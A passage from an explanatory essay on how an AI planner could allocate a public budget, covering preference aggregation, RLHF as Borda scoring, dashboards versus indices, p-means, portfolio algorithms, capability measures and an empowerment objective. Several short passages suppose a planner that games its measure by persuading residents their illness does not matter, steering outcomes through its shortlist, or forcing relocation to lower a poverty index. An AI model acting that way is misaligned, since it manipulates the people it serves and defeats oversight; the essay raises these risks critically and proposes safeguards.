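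The usual reply is that overriding people's preferences is paternalistic. The economist Richard Layard defended using people's own reports of satisfaction on these grounds, warning that if we accept the idea of false consciousness, we "play God and decide what is good for others". Adler and Decancq make a similar argument from autonomy. If a man prefers his life before a policy to his life after it, a planner that scores his life higher afterwards has replaced his judgement with its own.

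Adler and Decancq would first "launder" preferences, correcting those that rest on false information or contradict each other, and perhaps removing sadistic ones. But laundering may not change the preferences of a woman who places no value on schooling because nobody ever offered her any, since she may be consistent and well informed about the schools near her. Deferring to her partly means deferring to whoever limited her options. But a ministry that can dismiss any preference as adapted to limited options can ignore what anyone wants.

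One compromise is to use a common index below a basic floor and people's own priorities above it. Everyone below the floor would count as worse off than everyone above it. This ranking is consistent, but it ignores people's preferences below the floor, and above the floor it may not always rank someone who has more in every dimension as better off. Adaptation would then distort comparisons only among people who already have the basics. The ministry can check for adaptation by offering schooling to some of the women who say they don't want it and asking them again a year later.

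### A planner that knows what each person wants

Economists estimate priorities from people's choices, their satisfaction scores or their answers about what they would pay. Researchers in Marseille, for example, used a willingness-to-pay survey to calculate equivalent incomes for combinations of income and health. An AI planner could interview every resident and update its estimates as they talked. But the proof of the cycle already assumes that the planner knows both residents' priorities exactly, so better estimates can't help decide which premise to give up.

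Developers of language models have mostly built a common yardstick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this method treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the reward model ranks answers by Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

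This can make the result depend on which alternatives people see. Suppose 60% of residents prefer a clinic to cash and 40% prefer cash, so the clinic wins. The planner then adds vouchers, which are almost the same as cash but slightly worse in everyone's view. Cash beats the clinic for 40% of residents and vouchers for all of them, so its average score is 0.7. The clinic beats each alternative for 60%, so its score is 0.6, and cash now wins. A planner that writes its own list of proposals could therefore change the outcome without any change in residents' preferences.

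A planner that scores every resident's life with one learned reward gives up respect for individual preferences, even though developers built the reward from preferences. It can still satisfy dominance if the reward rises with every dimension. The training data also make it hard to leave anyone unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice of making people choose between two options without letting them say the options are incomparable.

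Other researchers keep people's preferences separate and give up dominance. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. They summarise everything a system does as a list of its average effects on those features, which they call its impact. Each person's gain is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

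For example, suppose a plan raises health by 3 and lowers income by 2 for both residents. Person 1's welfare changes by 3 × 3 − 2 = 7, and person 2's by 3 − 3 × 2 = −3. A planner that maximised the sum would accept the plan because the net gain is 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the sum while limiting how much anyone may lose. A limit of zero would rule out this plan.

The sum also requires a comparison between people that their preferences don't supply. If person 2's valuation were 3h + 9y instead of h + 3y, person 2 would rank the options the same way, but the loss would be 9 and the planner would reject the plan. In the standard model of choice that Wojtowicz and colleagues start from, the size of the numbers reflects how reliably someone picks the option they prefer. Unless someone rescales the numbers, a resident who answers erratically because she is tired or confused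 will count for less.

Residents could also exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying if the system follows the priorities of one person drawn at random, or decides each question by a suitable vote that ignores how strongly people feel. Following one random person's priorities avoids comparing people's gains, but could be very bad for everyone else.

They illustrate their methods with real preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, but these are mostly opinions about what a system should do for other people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns against confusing such opinions with preferences about one's own life. A resident may think the sickest person should get the kidney and still want it for herself, so a planner that adds up both kinds of answer isn't measuring anyone's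 welfare.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the wider idea that AI systems should maximise people's combined preferences. The usual technical argument for it is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if people and the AI system all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and the system always follows unanimous preferences, then its objective must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rational agents needn't satisfy those axioms, that some options may be incomparable even for one person, and that comparing people requires a moral justification. They accept that some comparisons are easy, for example that one person's wish to avoid severe illness should outweigh another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask. They also think that a single planner for all of humanity would be inefficient and would concentrate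 a dangerous amount of power.

Preferences also change, partly because of the systems that measure them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that current methods optimise a fixed snapshot of preferences, while people and the world keep changing. But a planner that used continually updated preferences could improve its results by changing those preferences. If it persuaded Ann that her illness didn't matter, her equivalent income would rise by $1,500, probably at much lower cost than treating her. To guard against this, the ministry could judge each plan by the priorities residents had before the planner proposed it, and have people who don't work with the planner conduct the next interviews.

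Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace combined preferences with standards for each AI system's role, negotiated by the people it affects. They don't say what the standard should be for a system that divides a public budget, and any standard that ranks residents by need would still have to give up one of the two premises. Residents might agree to a common index because they can all check it, even if none of them thinks it describes a good life. They could use it to decide how much help each household gets, and let each household choose between medical care and cash. This respects people's priorities within their own share, but it doesn't work for a well or a road, which the planner has to build in one place for everyone.

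## One number or several

A well or a road affects the whole district, so the ministry needs a way to compare plans that help different people in different respects. An index combines the indicators into a single number for each plan, while a dashboard reports them separately.

### What each is good for

If safety improves and nutrition gets worse, a dashboard lets residents see both changes and argue about the trade-off, whereas an index might not change at all. Ravallion, who criticised the MPI's weights, also doubts that composite indices add much to monitoring their components separately.

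A dashboard can also use the best data for each indicator, because its figures don't have to describe the same households. It could take data on violence from private interviews, deaths from hospital records and pollution from monitoring stations. In *Beyond GDP*, Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) point out that it can even combine figures about different populations, such as the percentage of women in parliament and the percentage of people who lack clean energy. The UK's dashboard of national well-being has 59 indicators and New Zealand's has 62.

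A dashboard with many indicators and no weights doesn't set priorities or give an overall direction. It also can't show whether the same people suffer several deprivations at once. An index that counts deprivations household by household can do all three. It also gives newspapers a figure to report and planners a rule for choosing between options.

Alkire and colleagues compare dashboards, composite indices such as the HDI, and counting-based indices such as the MPI on eight criteria, and conclude that counting-based indices meet all eight. Two of the three researchers invented the leading counting method, and the verdict on at least one criterion, sustainability, is generous. That criterion, the only one that mentions optimising the measure, requires that doing so not force people to exhaust the planet's resources. Alkire and colleagues write only that counting-based indices "might cohere"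 with this requirement, and that nobody currently checks.

### The UN's 31 indicators

The United Nations faced the same choice in 2026. Its member states had asked for a limited set of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. In May, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a four-part dashboard in *Counting What Counts* (2026).

| Part | Number of indicators | Examples |
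|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, loneliness, feeling safe when walking alone after dark |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, multidimensional poverty index |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, stock of produced capital |

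This dashboard covers safety and loneliness, which the global MPI leaves out. It also includes a multidimensional poverty index to measure overlapping deprivations.

The group's reasons were mostly practical. A dashboard shows a government where it is doing badly and what it might fix. Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on, so most governments could start at once. The group also thought that some violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, can't be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and wanted qualitative monitoring and institutional safeguards alongside the numbers.

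The group accepted that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another deteriorates. It therefore recommended developing a few headline indicators, but its members couldn't agree on any. They described two possibilities, one of which adjusts household income per person for inequality. The group didn't settle on a formula, but the adjustment could use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has everything. A simple version would multiply income by (1 − Gini)/(1 − reference Gini). With a reference of 0.4, a country with an average income of $10,000 and a Gini of 0.5 would score about $8,300.

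The other possibility is to make further deductions when health, environmental quality or another dimension falls short of a benchmark. This requires weights that reflect people's preferences. The group said that researchers have estimated them for life expectancy but not yet for some of the other dimensions.

The United Nations (2026) then received more than 160 submissions over the summer from member states, researchers, civil society groups and financial institutions. According to its 4 September summary of the resulting paper, views remained divided. Some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and some wanted a single composite index. The summary doesn't identify which governments held which view. The process resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

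Commentators split in much the same way. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed published reactions to the expert group's report, found that some thought only a composite index could compete with GDP, while others feared that a single figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond it. Some also thought governments would struggle to set priorities with 31 indicators.

### Whether a planner can avoid adding up

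Governments can leave this question open for years, because people can read a dashboard and draw their own conclusions. But a planner with only the 31 indicators would have no rule for choosing between a plan that reduces loneliness and one that reduces pollution.

In *On dashboards and indicators*, Fleurbaey (2026) argues that human decision-makers are in the same position. Consistent decisions reflect a ranking, which a numerical objective function can represent. A dashboard without an index therefore leaves decision-makers to construct one themselves. He wants governments to publish both, putting the index first and using the dashboard to explain changes in it.

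Spending involves trade-offs, however people decide on it, but we can infer little about the objective behind it from a single choice. Suppose officials choose a plan that raises nutrition by 6 points and safety by 3 over one that raises nutrition by 4 and safety by 8. They have given up five points of safety for two of nutrition. If they used a weighted sum, nutrition must have more than 2.5 times the weight of safety, but it could have three times the weight or fifty times. They may also have used some other rule, or no rule that they could write down.

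The argument also assumes consistency, which a group of people may not have even if each member does. Suppose three councillors rank three projects:

- The first prefers the clinic to the road and the road to the school.
- The second prefers the road to the school and the school to the clinic.
- The third prefers the school to the clinic and the clinic to the road.

Two of the three then prefer the clinic to the road, two prefer the road to the school, and two prefer the school to the clinic. No objective function can represent these majority preferences, because any function that scores the clinic above the road and the road above the school must also score the clinic above the school.

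Officials who can't compare two options may also pick one without thinking it better, which can lead to waste. A ministry that can't rank clinics against roads might give up a planned ten-bed clinic for a road, and later give up the road for an eight-bed clinic. Neither swap looked like a mistake, but the ministry has lost two beds. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule doesn't require an exchange rate between clinics and roads, so people can avoid obvious waste with much less than a complete index.

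The argument also leaves open who makes the trade-offs. The planner could predict the effect of each plan on every indicator and let an elected council choose. But a council can't compare ten thousand plans, so the planner has to draw up a shortlist, which gives the planner a good deal of power. If every plan on the shortlist includes the patrol and none includes the food programme, the planner has already decided between them.

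The list could follow Fleurbaey's own proposal. He thinks no single index can suit a society whose members disagree about justice, so each reasonable school of thought should have its own index and dashboard. He names four schools: egalitarian, libertarian, meritocratic and utilitarian. The ministry could run the planner once with each index and give the council the four results.

Indices based on different ideas of justice might lead to very different plans. A simple libertarian index that Fleurbaey describes divides a person's income after taxes and benefits by their market income. Someone who earns $10,000 and keeps $7,000 scores 0.7, while someone who earns $1,000 and receives $200 in aid scores 1.2. A planner that helped whoever scored lowest would start with the richer person, though the council would at least know which idea of justice the plan was based on.

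### Plans that no weights select

The planner can rule out some plans without deciding how to weigh the objectives against each other. If one plan is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one, nobody who cares only about those objectives has a reason to choose the other. The remaining plans form the Pareto frontier.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning applies this idea to AI systems that make a series of decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The multi-objective version keeps a separate reward for each objective or each group of people, so every policy has a list of scores instead of a single score.

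The frontier is often too large to be much help. With 31 indicators, hardly any plan beats another on all of them. If two plans were equally likely to lead on each indicator, independently of the rest, the chance that either one led on all 31 would be about one in a billion. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) adds that the frontier takes a lot of computation to find and doesn't show officials how to weigh the trade-offs.

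Trying different weights and keeping only the policies that come out best under some of them can miss good compromises. Suppose the district has two villages and enough money for one hospital or two small health posts. A hospital brings 10 units of benefit to the village that gets it and none to the other. Two health posts bring 4 units to each village. The three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and all three are on the Pareto frontier.

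If the northern village has weight w and the southern village has weight 1 − w, the hospitals score 10w and 10(1 − w), and the health posts score 4. Whatever w is, one of the hospitals scores at least 5, so no choice of weights ranks the health posts first, although many residents might think them the fairest option. A planner that maximises the score of the worse-off village would choose the health posts, because that score is 4 with them and 0 with either hospital.

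### Fair on average or fair in the result

The planner could also toss a coin to decide which village gets the hospital. Each village would then get 5 units on average, more than the 4 it would get from a health post, but the village that loses the toss would get nothing.

Whether the coin toss counts as fair depends on whether we average the scores before or after combining them into one number. Let G be the list of the villages' total scores from one run of a policy, E the average over all the ways the run could turn out, and f the rule that turns a list of scores into one number, here the minimum. Scalarised expected returns, f(E[G]), averages each village's score and then takes the minimum. Expected scalarised returns, E[f(G)], takes the minimum in each possible result and then averages those minimums.

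| Policy | Average benefit to the north | Average benefit to the south | Scalarised expected returns | Expected scalarised returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in the north | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital in the south | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two health posts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between hospitals | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

By one calculation the coin toss is the best policy, but by the other it is no better than simply picking a village. The order of calculation makes no difference with a weighted sum, so this problem arises only when the ministry uses a rule that responds to inequality.

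Kim and colleagues explain that expected scalarised returns suits cases where the result of a single run matters most, and that scalarised expected returns suits policies that people run many times while the rewards accumulate. The district will build only one hospital, so the ministry should look at the single result. Choosing a village for a mobile clinic every month is closer to the repeated case, but the villages could take turns, which would give each the same average without leaving anything to chance.

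Benefits also have to be able to accumulate. A child who needed treatment in a month when the clinic was elsewhere may gain nothing from its next visit.

### A dial for inequality

The ordinary average and the minimum are the two ends of a family of rules called generalised p-means. For N people or groups with positive scores x₁ to x_N, the formula is

f(x, p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p)

Here p can be any number up to 1. The formula doesn't work at p = 0 or at minus infinity, so economists use the values it approaches there. The table applies the formula to three households with scores of 1, 4 and 16.

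| p | What the rule does | Result for 1, 4 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the ordinary average (utilitarian welfare) | 7 |
| 0 | Multiplies the scores and takes the Nth root (Nash welfare) | 4 |
| −1 | Takes the harmonic mean | 2.3 |
| −∞ | Takes the lowest score (egalitarian welfare) | 1 |

Lower values of p give more priority to people with low scores. Fleurbaey recommends the same formula for egalitarian indices, with 1 − p as the degree of aversion to inequality. The formula gives the score that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual scores. At p = 0, three households with scores of 1, 4 and 16 are as good as three with 4 each, so the planner would give up as many as 9 of the 21 units to make the households equal.

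Only this family satisfies several standard conditions together, including that a gain for anyone counts as an improvement, that it doesn't matter who holds which score, and that changing everyone's units in the same way doesn't change the ranking. At p = 0, even doubling only one person's scores doesn't change the planner's choice, which is useful when nobody knows how to put different people's welfare on the same scale.

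A small change in p can reverse a decision. For p above 0, a hospital in one village has a p-mean of 10 × 2^(−1/p), and the two health posts have a p-mean of 4. The hospital has the higher p-mean only if p is above about 0.76. An official who chose 0.8 would therefore build the hospital, and one who chose 0.75 would build the health posts, yet few people could say which of those numbers is closer to their idea of fairness.

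### A short list for every value of p

Kim and colleagues' algorithm therefore finds a small set of policies, which they call a portfolio, that works for every p, so officials don't have to specify one. The user sets a quality level α. If α is 0.9, then for every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve at least 90% of the highest possible p-mean.

The algorithm starts at a very low value of p, p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), which is about −23.6 for 12 groups and an α of 0.9. At p₀, a policy's worst-off group always scores at least 90% of the policy's p-mean, so the best policy for p₀ is also good enough for every lower p.

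The algorithm then looks for a higher value of p up to which the same policy is still good enough. For any set of scores, the p-mean never falls as p rises. So if a policy's value at p = −2 is at least 90% of the best possible value at p = −1, the policy is good enough for every p in between. The algorithm tests such intervals, halving them until one passes. It then finds the best policy for the upper end of that interval, adds that policy to the portfolio, and repeats until it reaches p = 1.

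Kim and colleagues prove that the size of the portfolio grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. As p rises from minus infinity to 1, the best possible value can grow by at most a factor of κ, and each policy covers a certain part of that growth. If κ is 100, the ratio is about 44 for an α of 0.9 and 21 for an α of 0.8, though the theorem leaves open a constant that multiplies it. The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups or the number of possible policies. It does require every reward to be above zero. If a policy can leave a village with nothing, as a single hospital does, κ is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

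They tested the algorithm in three domains. In a taxi simulation, a driver who can carry one passenger at a time must divide the work among four routes. In a disaster simulation, an official shares limited supplies among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from critical infrastructure. The third domain was a real problem from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health information to mothers in automated weekly voice messages. Its health workers can phone only some of the women, and the objectives favour different social groups.

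The table gives each portfolio's result at the value of p where it did worst, as a share of the best result possible. The comparison columns give average results for portfolios of the same size, made by randomly picking either values of p or policies.

| Domain | Policies in portfolio | Algorithm | Random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
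| Disaster relief | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster relief | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

A handful of policies was enough in every domain. But the figures compare results only with the best of the policies that Kim and colleagues had already trained, so they don't show how much better an untried policy might be. The taxi results were also erratic. A portfolio of eight reached 0.87, less than the portfolio of three, probably because of randomness in training.

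The algorithm can be slow because it has to find the best policy for many values of p. With seven policies in the health domain, it did this 69 times. A faster version, which concentrates on the range of p where the portfolio seems weakest, did it seven times and still reached 0.990. The faster version lost more in the disaster domain, where it reached 0.921 with five policies, compared with 1.000 for the full algorithm.

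### What a portfolio leaves to officials

Officials still have to choose a policy from the portfolio, but they can look at how each one affects each group instead of debating the value of p. A council that picked the health posts over a hospital would be acting as if p were below 0.76, even if its members had never considered p.

The quality level, α, affects which policies the council sees. With an α of 0.8, a portfolio for the two villages needs only the health posts, because they achieve at least 80% of the best possible p-mean at every p. With an α of 0.9, it also needs a hospital. The p-mean doesn't depend on who has which score, so a hospital in the north and a hospital in the south count as equally good, and the algorithm doesn't need to list both. The council might therefore see only the plan for a northern hospital, even though the choice of location matters most to the villagers.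 The ministry can correct this by asking the planner to add any policy that does about as well as a listed one but benefits different people.

Someone also has to define the groups and score their benefits before the algorithm starts. The formula weights every group equally, so if the ministry defines one group of 50 people and another of 5,000, each person in the small group counts a hundred times as much as each person in the large one. Officials who see only the finished portfolio can't tell that someone has already decided how to weight people.

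### Floors

The ministry can also settle some trade-offs in advance and leave the rest to the planner or the council. A floor does this by ruling out any plan that leaves a person, group or dimension below a minimum. Alkire and colleagues include minimum standards among their eight criteria because gains for people who are already doing well shouldn't hide other people's shortfalls. For example, some people having three PhDs doesn't make up for others never having gone to school.

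If each village must get at least 3 units of benefit, only the health posts are acceptable, and the ministry doesn't have to choose a value of p. If the minimum is 5, only the coin toss meets it, and only on average, so the ministry has to specify whether the minimum applies to averages or to actual results. A strict minimum on actual results would rule out almost everything, since nearly any plan has some chance of going badly. A workable rule might allow a 5% chance of falling below the minimum, but someone would have to justify choosing 5%.

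A floor also implies an exchange rate between goals. Suppose the ministry requires 95% of residents to live within half an hour of a police post. If lowering this to 94% would free enough money to bring clean water to 200 more households, then keeping the floor at 95% means those households go without it. This may be the right decision, but officials should know that they are making it. The planner can calculate what each floor gives up on other goals and report it with each plan.

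### Priority orderings

When no plan meets every floor, the ministry has to decide which floor to relax first. It may be tempted to rank the dimensions, because a ranking requires no weights. Under a strict priority ordering, the planner compares plans on the top dimension and uses the next one only to break ties.

Sen rejected rankings of this kind, in which a lower dimension counts only when the higher ones tie, and they suit a planner especially badly. Suppose health ranks first and schooling second, both on scales from 0 to 100. One plan is predicted to bring health to 70.01 and schooling to 20, and another to bring them to 70 and 90. The planner has to pick the first plan, even though its advantage of 0.01 in health is probably smaller than the error in the predictions. Predictions with several decimal places almost never tie exactly, so schooling, and any dimension ranked below it,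 would hardly ever affect the planner's choice.

Leximin does the same thing between people, and so does the p-mean when p is minus infinity.

A strict priority ordering is also an exception to Fleurbaey's claim that a number can represent any consistent ranking. If health has strict priority over schooling and both vary continuously, each level of health needs its own range of numbers to hold all the levels of schooling, and the number line doesn't have room for that many ranges. His claim also requires that very small changes don't reverse clear preferences. A planner could still follow the ordering by comparing one dimension at a time, so acting consistently doesn't require an index, but this is a bad way to do it.

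The ministry might try to repair the ordering by treating health levels within one point of each other as tied. But this can make the planner rank option A above B, B above C, and C above A.

| Plan | Health | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0 | 30 |
| B | 70.8 | 20 |
| C | 71.6 | 10 |

A and B are tied on health, so A beats B on schooling, and B beats C in the same way. But C is 1.6 points ahead of A on health, so C beats A. Rounding health to the nearest whole number before comparing plans would prevent this cycle, but a plan at 70.51 would then beat one at 70.49, regardless of schooling.

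It is better to give health priority only up to a set level, such as 70. Both plans in the earlier example reach it, so the planner would choose the one with better schooling. Health still takes priority below that level, so a district that stayed at 65 for ten years might spend those years giving up schools for tiny improvements in health. The ministry could reserve part of the budget for schooling, but officials would have to weigh schooling against health to decide how much.

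## Measuring what people are free to do

The ministry needs data on both schooling and health, whatever rule it uses to weigh them, and surveys nearly always record functionings. They show that a woman is undernourished or that a boy attends school, but not whether either had an alternative. The capability approach values that freedom, so a planner guided by surveys could improve every survey figure while leaving people with fewer choices.

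Alkire gives several reasons for using such data anyway. If the women in a district are much worse nourished than the men, they probably have less access to food, since there is no obvious reason why so many more women would choose to fast. Small children and people in intensive care can't make many choices, so their functionings may be the best evidence available. Freedom can also depend on someone else. A woman's freedom to take a job in town may depend on whether her husband would look after the children, and a survey can't easily record that as a fact about her.

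### When a deprivation index measures unfreedom

Alkire argues that M0 can measure capability poverty if most people value reaching each deprivation cutoff and would reach it if they could. The ministry must also be able to predict how many people would reasonably choose not to, such as those who are fasting, and set the poverty cutoff high enough to avoid counting them as poor, along with anyone the survey has recorded wrongly. If everyone who still counts as poor would rather not be deprived, each of their deprivations shows something they aren't free to do.

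In the district, where k is 1/2, a household can go without one of the four dimensions by choice and not count as poor. But a family that fasts and prefers to live in a simple hut would have two deprivations and count as poor. Alkire accepts that a cutoff allows everyone the same amount of abstention, although in reality the amount people abstain varies.

When the conditions hold, a poor person's deprivation shows a lack of freedom. Even then, the absence of a deprivation doesn't show that someone is free, because officials may have forced them to eat, move house or attend a class.

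### What a planner gains from compulsion

Suppose 100 households of equal size lack clean water and decent housing and have no other deprivations, so M0 is 0.5. The planner builds a new settlement with sound houses and piped water, and 80 households move there. The other 20 would rather stay near their fields and relatives. M0 is now 0.1, and the planner can bring it to zero by demolishing the old houses and making the last 20 households move. If that costs less than improving the old village, it is the best plan by this measure.

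The ministry could rule out forced relocation, but the planner might then withdraw the old village's bus and close its shop, neither of which is in the index. Compulsion is sometimes right, as when many countries require children to attend school. But M0 falls by the same amount whether people accept an improvement or the planner imposes it. Alkire quotes a 2009 commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which warned that high achievements may reflect the choices of "a benevolent dictator".

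One remedy is to record choice as part of the functioning, as Sen did when he distinguished fasting from going hungry. Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, prefers these "refined functionings" to a full account of what a person could have done, because nobody can observe the options a person didn't take. Researchers can at least ask people about those options. Schokkaert describes a questionnaire with more than 60 indicators of what people can do, which researchers have used in national surveys in Britain and Argentina. But residents who depend on the planner for housing may be reluctant to say it gave them no choice.

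### Counting options

Economists have also tried to measure freedom directly, by ranking the menus of options that people choose from. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

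They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it counts the options. To see why, suppose people can travel to town in various ways. By the first axiom, being able only to walk offers as much freedom as being able only to cycle. By the third, adding the bus to both menus keeps them equal, so walking and the bus offer as much freedom as cycling and the bus. In the same way, the bus alone is equal to a taxi alone, and adding cycling to both makes cycling and the bus equal to cycling and a taxi. Walking and the bus therefore offer as much freedom as cycling and a taxi, though the two menus have nothing in common. The same steps show that any two menus of the same length offer equal freedom, and the second axiom puts longer menus above shorter ones.

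Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this a "naive principle". Sen objected that options differ in worth. In his example, which Schokkaert recounts, a person is allowed only to hop home from work on one leg, though she would much rather walk. By the first axiom, she has as much freedom as if she were allowed only to walk.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) showed that ranking menus by counting their options follows mainly from the first axiom. He weakened the second, so that an extra option never reduces freedom but needn't increase it, and dropped the part of the third about removing options. The only rankings left are by the number of options, by that number up to some ceiling, or with all menus equal. A planner using any of these would treat a road to the hospital and a road to the racetrack as the same gain in freedom.

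The most familiar way to take the worth of options into account is to value a menu by its best option. Foster gives the example of Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this method, she loses nothing if society closes every other career to her. A planner using this method could remove every option except the one it expected each person to choose, and this compulsion would not lower the value of anyone's menu as long as the predictions were right. In *Capabilities and Nontrivial Indices of Health-Related Quality of Life*, Keiding (2018) proved that any index of capability sets that satisfies some plausible-looking axioms must take this form.

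Keiding avoids the problem by valuing the menu of options before anyone knows what the person will want. Suppose a girl is equally likely to end up preferring nursing or farming, and would value the one she prefers at 10 and the other at 2. A nursing course alone is worth 6 to her on average, while a choice between nursing and farming courses is worth 10, because she can choose after she learns which she prefers. Closing the farming course therefore lowers the average value of her options by 4, even if she would eventually have chosen nursing.

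But someone has to decide which preferences are possible and how likely each one is. Treating them all alike isn't neutral. Foster notes that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, a similar method proposed by Kenneth Arrow can reduce to counting the options.

### Power in bits

Some AI researchers have taken up this problem because they worry that AI systems will take decisions away from people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports large-scale evidence that conversations with AI assistants can disempower users, and suggests that optimising for short-term user satisfaction may contribute.

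*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective under which an AI system would try to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system wouldn't know or guess which of those goals anyone had. It would need a world model, which predicts how the world changes, and a model of how people would act if they had a given goal.

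A goal here is any set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which a particular woman owns a sewing machine. Her goal-attainment capability, C, is 1 in any state where the goal holds. In any other state it is

C(now) = γ × (expected value of C at the next step)

or 0 if the process has ended. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so C is roughly her chance of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.9 and she is certain to get the machine in two steps, C is 0.81. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of this formula from axioms but call the exact version a pragmatic choice.

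The expected value depends on what other people do, averaged over the goals they might have. This addresses a problem that Schokkaert attributes to the economist Kaushik Basu. If a clinic has one bed and three patients, any of them could use the bed, but only one at a time, so listing each patient's options separately exaggerates their freedom. In this model, a patient's C for getting the bed falls as the others become more likely to want it.

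A person's power, I, combines her capabilities for all the possible goals:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

A person who can certainly reach any one of two goals has one bit of power, and with four such goals she has two bits. Her capability for each goal is raised to the power ζ, which must be greater than 1 and makes reliable options count for more. With ζ at 2, four goals that she can each reach with a capability of 1/2 give her log₂(4 × (1/2)²), or 0 bits, the same as one certain outcome.

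Heitzig and Potham prove that a short list of axioms determines this formula except for ζ and the unit of measurement. Neutrality requires that power depend only on how well a person can reach goals, not on which goals they are. Another axiom requires that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Additivity requires that if two parts of a person's life don't affect each other, her total power is the sum of her power in each.

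An older measure, which AI researchers call empowerment, is based on how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Its standard form doesn't account for people's mistakes or add up the power of several people.

### Adding up across people, time and uncertainty

The power of the whole population at one moment is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where ξ is above 0 and sets the aversion to inequality. The axioms behind it include anonymity and a preference for moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. A third, which Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus, requires that adding someone with unlimited power to the population changes nothing. The table gives P for two people when ξ is 1.

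| Power of each person, in bits | Total bits | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | −0.32 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | −0.001 |

The equal division ranks highest, even though the first two rows have the same total and one person in the third row has the equivalent of 1,024 certain options. For a fixed number of people, P ranks situations exactly as a p-mean of people's effective numbers of options would, with p equal to −ξ. A ξ of 1 therefore corresponds to the harmonic mean, and the ministry faces the same difficulty in choosing ξ as it did in choosing p.

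Long-term power, L, covers the present and all later steps:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ × 2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

P₀ is P now, P₁ is P at the next step, and so on. E is the average over possible futures, and γᵣ sets how much less later power counts. The parameter η penalizes uneven power over time, as ξ does for uneven power between people. Suppose there is only one person, η and ξ are both 1, and we ignore γᵣ. Then one bit this year and one next year are better than two bits this year and none next year, by the same arithmetic as in the table.

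The last parameter, ρ, makes the system averse to uncertainty. Suppose ρ is 1 and a plan gives an even chance of a future worth 2 bits or one worth 0. L is then −log₂((0.25 + 1)/2), or about 0.68, which is less than the 1 it would be if the future were certain to be worth 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximisation, in which the probability of each action is proportional to 2^(βQ). Q is the long-term power that the system expects after the action, adjusted for uncertainty, and β sets how strongly the system favours better actions. With β at 5, an action whose Q is one bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely. They prefer this to always choosing the highest L because they expect their measure to miss important aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive these to terrible levels, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

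This works less well when there are many plans. If one plan out of 10,000 is a bit better than the rest, which are all equally good, the planner picks it only about 0.3% of the time with β at 5. Raising β to 18 increases this to about 96%, but a bad plan that the world model overrates by the same amount would then be just as likely to be picked.

### Protecting someone's last choice

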